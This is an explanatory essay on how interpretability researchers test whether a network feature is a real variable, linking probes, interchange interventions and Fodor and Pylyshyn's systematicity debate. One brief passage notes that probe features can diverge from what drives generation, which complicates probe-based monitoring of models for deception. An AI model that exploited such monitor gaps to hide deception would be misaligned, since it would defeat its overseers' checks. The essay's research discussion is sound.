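# Systematicity as a test of whether a model represents a concept

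## What it means to find a variable inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but no one wrote the program those numbers implement, so much of the work is picking out a part of the network and proposing what it represents. Researchers typically claim that the part represents a concept, such as the gender of a character in a story, or that it acts as a variable, meaning that it can take different values and the rest of the computation uses each value in the same way.

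One demanding standard for such claims combines requirements from different works. Deliberate changes to the proposed variable should keep having the right effect at values outside the range in which the researchers found it, and in combinations with other variables that they had not tried. This kind of generality is called systematicity, a term from an older dispute in cognitive science over whether neural networks could explain thought. Because the standard requires more than the usual evidence, this section covers the usual evidence first.

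### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The base version of BERT, a much-studied language model from 2018, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list.

Researchers can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, which gives them several candidates for the parts that matter. The simplest is a neuron, a unit that outputs a single number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for units in the middle of the MLP, a block inside each layer of current language models. A direction is a weighted sum of many of the numbers, so a network could store the politeness of a sentence as a little of entry 12, a little of entry 300, and small amounts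 of other entries. A subspace is a group of directions and can hold more than one number. Researchers call any of these a feature when they propose it as a unit of representation.

The word "feature" also has a second, confusing use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers apply it to properties of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the thing inside the system that carries the information, from the content, which is what the information is about. Here, "feature" refers to the vehicle.

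Early researchers hoped to find each concept in a single neuron. The standard reason for giving up on this, described by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Each direction on the list is a candidate feature. However, how fine-grained the list is depends on the experimenter's choices, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers lack a principled basis for preferring one list to another.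 The approach also relies on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts along directions. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the effects of pushing an activation along a straight line are less clear when a concept has some other geometry.

Late in 2026, researchers began to dispute the case against using neurons as units of analysis. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main function. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. According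 to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Cleaner units would make features easier to find, but they wouldn't settle what a feature has to do to count as a variable.

### Reading, steering and swapping

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers give the model sentences with known labels, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, train the classifier to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new sentences. If the classifier predicts well, the property can be recovered from the activations. Probing doesn't alter the model's computation, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

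To steer a model, researchers pick a vector *v*, multiply it by a strength α and add it to the activation *h*, so that the later layers receive *h* + α*v*. If a larger α makes the model refuse more requests, then *v* gives some control over refusal.

An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation, rather than shifting it as steering does. Researchers run the model on one input, the source, and save part of its activation. They then run the model on another input, the base, with the saved part substituted for the corresponding part, and observe the output. This is most useful when researchers already have a candidate algorithm in mind, because they can use it to predict what the output should be after each swap.

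All of these methods can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### A swap worked by hand

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the swap with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, *p* and *q*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two neurons, H₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and H₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*, and outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero.

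| *p*, *q* | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| true, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The obvious algorithm stores *p* and *q* and outputs true if both are true. To test whether H₁ stores *p*, we run the network on the base input (false, true), but replace H₁'s value with the one it has on the source input (true, true). The same replacement in the algorithm changes *p* to true, so the algorithm outputs true. The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs false. H₁ is therefore not the variable *p*, even though the network gets every ordinary input right.

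Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Four bases and four sources make 16 possible swaps of H₁, and the outputs match on 15, for a score of 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output false would match the algorithm on 12.

The swap failed because of the choice of coordinates. Rotating the pair (H₁, H₂) by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ and Y₂ = 0.94H₂ − 0.34H₁, which equal *p* and *q* up to rounding. If we move Y₁ across instead and rotate back, the same swap comes out true (0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08), and the network agrees with the algorithm on all 16 swaps.

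Nobody knows the right rotation for a real model in advance, so distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains networks. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. They freeze the network, run many swaps in the rotated coordinates, compare each output with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjust the rotation to reduce the disagreement. This produces an alignment map, a function that translates activations into values of the proposed variables. If the network and the algorithm agree on every matching intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close they come to full agreement.

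Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). With one variable for the equality of each pair, the method reached 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

### Present, used, or a variable

Reports often conflate three claims: that an activation contains information about a property, that the model uses that information, and that the model has a variable for the property.

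Presence is the easiest to show and the least informative. Elazar and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar gap in two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the features behind a probe's score are largely different from those that drive the text the model generates. This complicates the increasingly common use of probes to monitor models for deception.

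Steering and removal experiments can show that a model uses a representation, but showing that it has a variable takes more evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal. The experiment identifies a control handle, since the output changes with the steering strength α. The claim that the model *has a refusal variable* is stronger, and evidence for it would include transfer to other input distributions, effects specific to refusal and, ideally, interventions that combine properly with the model's other computations. Even specificity is hard to achieve. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering single concepts with sparse autoencoder features also shifted other concepts significantly.

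In one experiment by Geiger and colleagues, an apparent variable turned out to be two simpler ones. They took a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word ("taxi" and "car"), and looked for a variable recording whether one word entails the other. They found a subspace with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But when they fitted a second rotation inside that subspace, it split almost perfectly (up to 98%) into a part for each word's identity. The subspace encoded the two words, and the model presumably compared them later. They ran the same check on the equality network, searching its subspace for *w* = *x* for the identity of the first object. The search scored about 50%, which is chance, so that subspace does seem to encode the relation rather than the objects.

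### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes tests for representation based on conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. By these tests, a set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

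The information criterion holds if some probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set. It is based on mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which measures how much the activation *h* reduces uncertainty about the property Z. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), the remaining uncertainty, so an expected loss below H(Z) guarantees that the activation carries information about Z. In the AND network, the coordinate Y₁ meets the criterion for *p*, but Y₂ fails it because Y₂ equals *q*, which reveals nothing about *p* when the four inputs are equally common.

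To test whether a model uses information about Z, researchers remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives an example from a referee in which a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If the split becomes 50–50 after the removal, the model was using information about singular and plural. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output may well be worse, but it still favors a singular verb, so the experiment is no evidence that it was using that information.

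Leaving everything else as it was is hard. Nobody can see directly how the later layers decode an activation, so Harding uses probes as substitutes for those layers. The intervention should make the predictions of every plausible, successful probe for number less certain, while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence. In practice, researchers can train only some of these probes, for some of these properties.

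The notion of misrepresentation is meant to explain errors. Suppose a BERT model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding's test is to shift the activation until the probes move towards "noun", while holding other properties steady. If the model then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activation was misrepresenting the word. If the probability doesn't change, that explanation fails. An activation that carries no information about parts of speech cannot misrepresent them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a version that induces an error instead of repairing one. Transplanting the information from an input that has the property into an activation that lacks it should make the model predictably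 more likely to treat its input as having the property. This is very close to an interchange intervention.

Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and does not offer them as strictly necessary and sufficient. She expects real experiments to approximate them to varying degrees.

### Passing on a narrow set of inputs

These criteria are all relative to a task, which Harding defines as a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average over inputs the researchers chose, and the scores Geiger and colleagues report for their learned rotations come from the training data. A feature can therefore meet every criterion on a small set of inputs and still not be what its label suggests.

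Suppose a model completes sentences like "Four pens at 2 dollars each cost", and a researcher tests it on one to five pens, always at 2 dollars. One of the model's features holds the total cost (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10), but the researcher thinks it holds the number of pens. A probe can recover the number of pens perfectly by halving the total. When the researcher erases the feature, the model's answers scatter over the five totals, so the model was using it. On a garbled prompt about four pens, the model answers 10, as if there were five pens, and setting the feature to its usual level for four pens changes the answer back to 8. The feature has met the criteria for information, use and misrepresentation, yet on these inputs no experiment could distinguish the number of pens from the cost. Harding allows that when two properties go together in the data and no intervention can change one without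 the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. One remedy she mentions is to look for inputs on which the two properties vary separately.

When pens cost 3 dollars each and the feature is set to its old level for four pens, the model still answers 8, but the right answer is 12. A different failure would show up only with a sixth pen. The later layers might only store five patterns, with an answer for each, and do no multiplication. Moving the feature one step past its level for five pens would then produce nothing sensible. Should a feature count as a variable for the number of pens only if changing it also gives the right answer for six pens, and for pens at a new price?

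## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

The idea that a representation should keep working in new combinations comes from a dispute in the 1980s over whether neural networks could explain human thought. Connectionists thought they could. They modelled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, the family of machines to which today's language models belong. Their opponents, the classicists, held that the mind manipulates structured symbols, much as a conventional computer does. The best-known classicist attack came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

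1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. (Their own example has "the girl" in place of Mary.)
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Structured representations explain it, because the two thoughts have the same parts.
4. Nothing about a connectionist network guarantees it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent things. They accepted that it could be one at a lower level, because a network can implement a classical machine, just as transistors can. Their argument leaves open whether the brain does this.

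### Constituents

Both sides agreed that the mind contains representations but disagreed about whether those representations have constituents. A constituent is a part that is itself a representation, as "Mary" is in "John loves Mary".

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it has written an expression of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The tape machine responds to the form of the expression, so the same rule lets it infer "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". In the network, the label "A&B" contains an "A", but the unit it labels has no such part, and renaming every unit would not change how the network runs. Likewise, renaming a feature that a researcher has labelled "number of pens" would not change how the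 model runs.

Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituents either. Single units may represent nothing, and even those that represent something may not be constituents. If a network represents a cup by activating features such as "has a handle", then having a handle is part of the definition of a cup, which is a different relation from the one "Mary" has to a sentence about her as its constituent.

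A network could also represent "John loves Mary" as a set of three features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. This fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which has the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would separate the two, but then the network would need nearly as many basic features as there are sentences. Also, if John-as-subject and John-as-object are both basic features, they share only part of their labels, so there is no reason why a mind with one should have the other. When researchers use a sparse autoencoder to describe an activation, they too get a list of active features with a strength for each, so sensible feature labels aren't enough to establish who loves whom.

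### From productivity to systematicity

An older argument for constituents, most closely associated with Noam Chomsky, begins with productivity. A speaker can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite mind could do this only by building them from a finite stock of parts. Connectionists could reject the premise, since nobody actually understands more than a finite number. Rumelhart and McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory for this, and noted that people easily follow other nested sentences, like those in "This Is the House That Jack Built". But they were willing to leave the matter open, because they thought systematicity led to the same conclusion from a weaker premise.

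The weaker premise is that some abilities come together. A traveller with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. This doesn't hold for single words, since someone can know "cat" without knowing "conifer". If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then the abilities to think related thoughts come together too. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind without these connections "punctate" and claimed that no such minds exist. They expected this to be true of animals as well, since it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

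Shared parts do not fully explain this. "Kicked the bucket" shares its words with many other phrases, but knowing those words is little help in working out that someone has died. So Fodor and Pylyshyn added a principle of compositionality, under which a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs. The connectionist Paul Smolensky doubted that representations work this way. He expected a network to represent coffee differently depending on whether the coffee was in a can or with a man, with only a family resemblance between the representations.

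Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. They argued that this conclusion follows only if "slower than" refers to the same relation in both premises, not merely to similar ones. It isn't enough that both relations are transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about whether turtles are slower than Ferraris.

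Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought that inference is systematic, which they called inferential coherence. If someone can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence about four people, they will also infer it from a sentence about three. On the classical account, a single operation that detaches part of a conjunction handles every case. In a network with a separate unit for each conjunction, a designer could wire up the cases with two and four people and leave out the case with three. A feature that gives the right answer for five pens and nonsense for six would have the same kind of gap.

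### Four sentences on a list

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a very small language to show that a mind can handle every combination correctly without representing the parts of a sentence separately. They consider a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. We can read *a* as John, *b* as Mary and *R* as "loves". A mind could store two names, a relation, and a rule that either name can go in either place. It could also store the four sentences as an unanalysed list. Both minds would behave perfectly, and for a language this small the list is probably the more efficient design.

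Now suppose that every mind in the population has all four sentences. The rule explains why, since any mind with the names, the relation and the rule has the whole set. The list doesn't explain it, because removing *bRa* leaves the other three entries unchanged, and a list of three sentences is just as possible as a list of four. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that the minds might really be using lists, but they argue that a theory that mentions only the lists cannot explain why no list is ever incomplete.

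Fodor and Pylyshyn made this complaint about connectionism in general. They anticipated the reply that a designer could add a *bRa* unit to every network that has an *aRb* unit. That would produce the right behaviour, but some natural mechanism would have to ensure the same pairing in every mind, and the only one they knew of was classical architecture.

A network could therefore give correct outputs on new combinations without meeting the 1988 challenge. This is one reason Goodale and Mascarenhas reject Lake and Baroni's claim to have met it. Lake and Baroni, two cognitive scientists, had trained networks on small artificial languages.

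### Whether thought is systematic

The philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed a similar idea in 1982, which he called the Generality Constraint. He held that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *a* is H, and likewise that *b* is F and that *c* is F. Evans proposed this as a requirement on thought, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that needs explaining.

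Philosophers disagree about how much recombination to require. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the generality constraint and defends a weaker one. Camp (2004), in *The generality constraint, nonsense, and categorial restrictions*, argues that a sentence can be absurd and still be significant if its syntax is in order. She therefore rejects a restriction that would exclude combinations such as "Caesar is a prime number" on the ground that numbers and emperors are the wrong sorts of thing to combine. Since so much depends on the version, *Varieties of the generality constraint* recommends that anyone who appeals to the constraint say exactly which one they mean.

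The philosopher Kent Johnson doubts that there is a good version of the systematicity claim. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (Johnson, 2004) starts from a natural definition, that a language is systematic if replacing a word with another of the same kind never makes a sentence ungrammatical. English doesn't meet this definition if the kinds are ordinary ones, such as verbs and adjectives. We can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "the basket is full" but not "John is fond".

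An obvious repair is to divide the kinds more finely, until all the words in each kind behave alike. Johnson objects that this would make systematicity true by definition, leaving nothing for a theory of the mind to explain. Johnson also objects that linguistics has no use for such fine-grained kinds. Consider "boil", "eat" and "cook". "The meat boiled" is fine, but "Mary boiled" can't mean that she boiled something. "Mary ate" is fine, but "the meat ate" is not. "Cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb, and "cook" belongs to both. Giving "cook" a kind of its own would not explain why it behaves like "boil" in one way and like "eat" in another.

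Johnson then imagines a network that accepts "John loves Sue" and rejects "Sue loves John". The language this network has learned is still perfectly systematic if "John" and "Sue" are different kinds of word in it. In that case, the network has got English wrong without failing to be systematic. Johnson concludes that connectionists may well have trouble explaining English, but not because of systematicity.

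Johnson finds only two reasons given for believing that thought is systematic, intuition and thought's supposed likeness to language. Robert Cummins, looking for cases outside language, suggested in 1996 that anyone who can see or imagine a scene with two objects in it can also see or imagine the scene with the objects swapped. But Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, and can't imagine the large sphere inside the small box. Even if Cummins is right, it's unclear how far his case supports classicism, because pictures also have parts that represent parts of a scene, and one can rearrange a picture without having anything like a sentence in the head.

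None of Johnson's examples is a person who can think that John loves Mary but can't think that Mary loves John. The examples count against the broad claim that everything of a kind recombines with everything else, but they leave the modest clusters that Fodor and Pylyshyn began with more or less intact. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defends the claim that thought is systematic by arguing that it is clearly true once it is stated carefully enough. Johnson's worry about kinds is harder to answer, because whether something counts as systematic depends on which parts are grouped together, and anyone who can choose the groups after seeing the failures can choose them so that those cases no longer count as failures.

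### Whether symbols explain it

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that even if thought is systematic, classicism doesn't explain its systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, summarise his counterexample, a machine with the vocabulary John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not any of these with the names swapped. The machine has constituents and compositionality, since each sentence consists of meaningful parts that determine what it means. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

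A richer grammar doesn't fix the argument. If the machine can put "not" in front of any sentence, then whenever it can represent S, it can also represent not-S, not-not-S, and so on. This relation is systematic, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John".

A classicist could add the assumption that any name may go in any position. Aizawa compares this with an assumption Ptolemy added to his astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could explain this only by assuming that the motion of the two planets was tied to the Sun's. Copernicus needed no extra assumption, because in his system both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Aizawa thinks an explanation of systematicity should not need an extra assumption either, and that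 connectionists and classicists both need one. This objection applies Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard to them, since they had told connectionists that stipulating systematicity was not enough.

Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that someone can contrive an unsystematic symbol system, but they argue that symbol systems are systematic by default. To block some combinations of names, a designer has to sort the names into groups and write a more complicated rule about which group may go where, and that complication needs a reason. This seems right, but it only gives us grounds to expect minds to be systematic and doesn't show that they have to be. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Phillips and Wilson, dissatisfied with an argument from defaults, proposed a repair in 2014. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, to specify exactly which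 symbolic theories must be systematic. If the repair succeeds, the conditions that single out those theories explain systematicity, and structured symbols alone are not enough to explain it.

### Whether networks can have constituents

Connectionists also attacked the claim about networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misdescribed their opponents. Connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so the two sides could not be divided over structure.

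Smolensky made the most discussed of these attempts. He agreed that systematicity was real and that getting it from a network would take ingenuity. He proposed the tensor product, which binds a vector for each role, such as subject, to a vector for whatever fills it, such as John. This gives the network an equivalent of constituent structure, although every unit may help represent every constituent.

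Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied with a dilemma. If connectionists cannot account for systematicity, they have no adequate theory of cognition. If they account for it with processes that are causally sensitive to constituents, they have at best described how a brain might implement a classical machine. Smolensky hoped that tensor products would let him explain systematicity without merely implementing a classical machine.

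Fodor and McLaughlin's reply to Smolensky was about causation. When a classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it physically writes "Mary", so that symbol can affect what the machine does next. In a tensor product, the units that help represent Mary may also help represent John, so it is less obvious that there is a separate "Mary" to have any effect. According to Hadley, their case rests on a general principle of nomological necessity, which concerns what must happen given the laws of nature. Hadley adds that if their analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any connectionist system then in existence would do better than Smolensky's.

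The two sides never agreed on whether connectionists had answered the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (Niklasson and van Gelder, 1994) lists connectionist models that their designers or others had offered as answers, and finds it generally unclear whether they were. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky against the charge of merely implementing a classical machine. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work, though by then the vectors Smolensky had in mind encoded the tree structures of classical theory.

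### What interpretability can borrow

Some of Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirements can be turned into a test for features inside a trained network, though they did not propose them for that purpose. Compositionality, for example, implies that a feature standing for the number of pens should make the same contribution to the calculation whether a pen costs 2 dollars or 3. A feature that means "four pens" at one price and "8 dollars" at another does not meet this requirement, much as "bucket" does not contribute its usual meaning to "kicked the bucket".

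The demand that constituents have causal effects is easier to meet now than in 1990, because researchers can intervene on activations. If they replace the part of an activation that seems to represent the subject of a sentence, and later layers then treat someone else as the subject, that part has causal effects in the ordinary experimental sense. This holds even if, as a strict classicist might object, the individual units do the causing. Voltages do the causing in a conventional computer, and nobody concludes that the symbols in its memory have no causal effects.

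Interventions can also distinguish the two ways of storing the four-sentence language, which behaviour alone cannot do. Suppose a network stores the list with one unit per sentence, in the order *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa*, *bRb*, and outputs the sentence whose unit is most active. The activation for *aRa* is (1, 0, 0, 0) and for *bRb* is (0, 0, 0, 1). A probe can identify the subject perfectly by checking whether the activity is in the first two units or the last two, which gives a subject direction of (−½, −½, ½, ½). If we run *aRa* and change its value along that direction to the value for *bRb*, we should get *bRa*, but we get (½, −½, ½, ½), in which three of the four sentences are tied. No rotation of the coordinates makes every such swap produce the right sentence. In a network with one pair of units for the subject and another for the object, copying the subject pair's values from *bRb* into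 *aRa* gives *bRa*.

Johnson's worry also applies here. If a feature fails in some combinations, researchers can always narrow its label to exclude the failures, for example from "number of pens" to "number of pens when the price is 2 dollars". The narrower label may be accurate, but the feature can't fail the test if its label is chosen this way. Researchers need to say in advance which values and which other variables the feature should combine with, and have a reason for that choice other than the results.

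Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument includes a claim about all minds of a kind, and that part doesn't transfer to interpretability. They wanted to know why there are no punctate minds, so it mattered to them that a connectionist network *could* be unsystematic. An interpretability researcher wants to know whether a particular trained network has a variable for the number of pens. It may have one even though its architecture didn't require it, and another network with the same architecture may have learned a list instead. Finding the variable in the first network would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but the argument also gives no reason to expect the variable to be missing.

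A model can fail a test of systematicity even when it represents the concept being tested. Aizawa's machine never writes "Mary loves John", yet it has a symbol for Mary that means the same thing wherever it appears. If a researcher changed the subject of one of its sentences and the machine failed to write the result, the cause would be the program's restrictions, not the symbol. Likewise, a feature inside a network can be a real constituent and still fail in some combinations because something later in the network blocks them.

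## When systematic behaviour is evidence of systematic representations

Most tests of systematicity look only at a network's output. Researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar words and count how many withheld combinations it gets right. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) use "behavioural systematicity" to mean correct output on new combinations of familiar parts. A network has representational systematicity if it internally represents the parts and their roles, and uses those representations to produce its output. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about representations, but Vegner and colleagues argue that much of the work presented as an answer to it measures only behaviour.

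Psychology has a familiar example of the gap between systematic behaviour and systematic representations. In one task, an animal sees two red shapes and then chooses between two blue shapes and a mixed pair of one red and one blue. The right choice is the two blue shapes, because they match each other as the red ones do. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal grasped the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were only responding to how varied the items in each set were, which doesn't require grasping any relation.

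### Three cases

Vegner and colleagues call a test valid if a network can pass it only by having the ability the test is meant to measure. They distinguish three cases.

In the first case, the network behaves systematically but the test is poor, so the result is not evidence about its representations either way. With the four-sentence language, for example, a network that saw all four sentences in training could pass any test by storing them as a list. Withholding *bRa* from training makes a better test, because the stored list would not include it.

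In the second case, the network passes a valid test. Anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's view should conclude that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues count passing the test as evidence, but they think proof requires looking inside the network. Finding no such representations there would be a major result, since it would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge.

The third case is failure on a valid test, which has two possible explanations. The network may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and fail to use them. A young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists may not reach for it because they are distracted. Likewise, a network with systematic representations can behave unsystematically because of one unsystematic component just before its output. Only examining the activations can distinguish the two explanations.

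### Hadley's three levels

A test is more demanding the more its sentences differ from the training sentences. In 1994, Hadley proposed three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to grade existing tests. Suppose a network's training data include "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim". The table adds a training sentence where one is needed.

| Level | Training sentence | Test sentence | What is new |
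|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Mary loves Jim | Mary loves John | The sentence, though each word has been in that position before |
| Quasi | Jim knows that John loves Mary | Jim knows that Mary loves John | The embedded clause, though simple sentences have had Mary as subject and John as object |
| Strong | Sally loves Jim | Jim loves Sally | "Sally" as an object, if training has her only as a subject |

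Strong systematicity also covers words that appear in new positions inside embedded clauses. Hadley thought it was the closest of the three to what people do.

A network can be weakly systematic without having one shared representation of Mary. It could learn unrelated features for Mary-as-subject and Mary-as-object, the arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, and still handle new sentences as long as training covers every word in every position. But if Sally appears only as a subject in training, the network will fail on "Jim loves Sally", because it won't have learned a feature for Sally-as-object. A test of weak systematicity therefore provides much less evidence about representations than a test of strong systematicity.

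Researchers can only know that a word is in a new position if they know every position it had in training. They usually don't know this for large language models, which are trained on a large part of the internet. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong behavioural systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves.

### What SCAN and COGS withhold

SCAN, a benchmark that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. One version tests the network on commands withheld from training at random, and another tests it on the commands with the longest action sequences. In the best-known version, the training set has "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs also appear in longer commands. The test set includes commands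 such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

The random version of SCAN is easier than it looks because, even with 98% of the commands withheld, each test command without an "and" appears in training about eight times on average, mostly as half of a longer command. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random version tests only weak systematicity. The "jump" version aims to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. But Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model can perform well on SCAN using simple modelling tricks, without any structured representations.

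COGS requires a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. A noun may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Other test sentences nest clauses more deeply than any in training, or put modifiers in new positions. For example, a network trained on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the modifier follows the object, has to translate "The cake on the table burned", where it follows the subject.

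Standard networks did badly on the last two kinds of change. Wu and colleagues then rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning and called the result ReCOGS. They removed unnecessary symbols, separated the effect of sentence length from that of nesting depth, and weakened an accidental link between a word's position and the number of its variable. COGS numbers each variable by the word's place in the sentence, counting from zero, so "plate" in the first sentence about cake is number 6 and "table" in the second is number 4. A network could represent the second sentence's meaning correctly and still fail because it had never had to produce such a low number for the noun in a modifier.

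The same kinds of network did much better on ReCOGS. Since the sentences' meanings hadn't changed, at least some of the earlier failures must have come from the notation. Vegner and colleagues treat this as a partial example of their third case, and conclude that neither success nor failure on COGS is much evidence about a model's representations.

### Lake and Baroni's artificial languages

Without special training, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) gets over 99% of the "jump" test wrong. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to fix this by giving a small transformer practice at learning new languages. They generated 100,000 training episodes, each using a language with its own rules. Every language had four words for colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange colours. In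 each episode, the network received up to 14 worked examples and a new phrase to translate into a row of coloured circles. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so anything it learned about a new language had to come from the examples in that episode.

The main test language used nonsense syllables as words and had three functions, which we can call "thrice", "surround" and "after". "Red thrice" means three red circles, "red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "red after blue" means blue, red. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, as "jump" does in SCAN, and the test phrases combined it with the functions.

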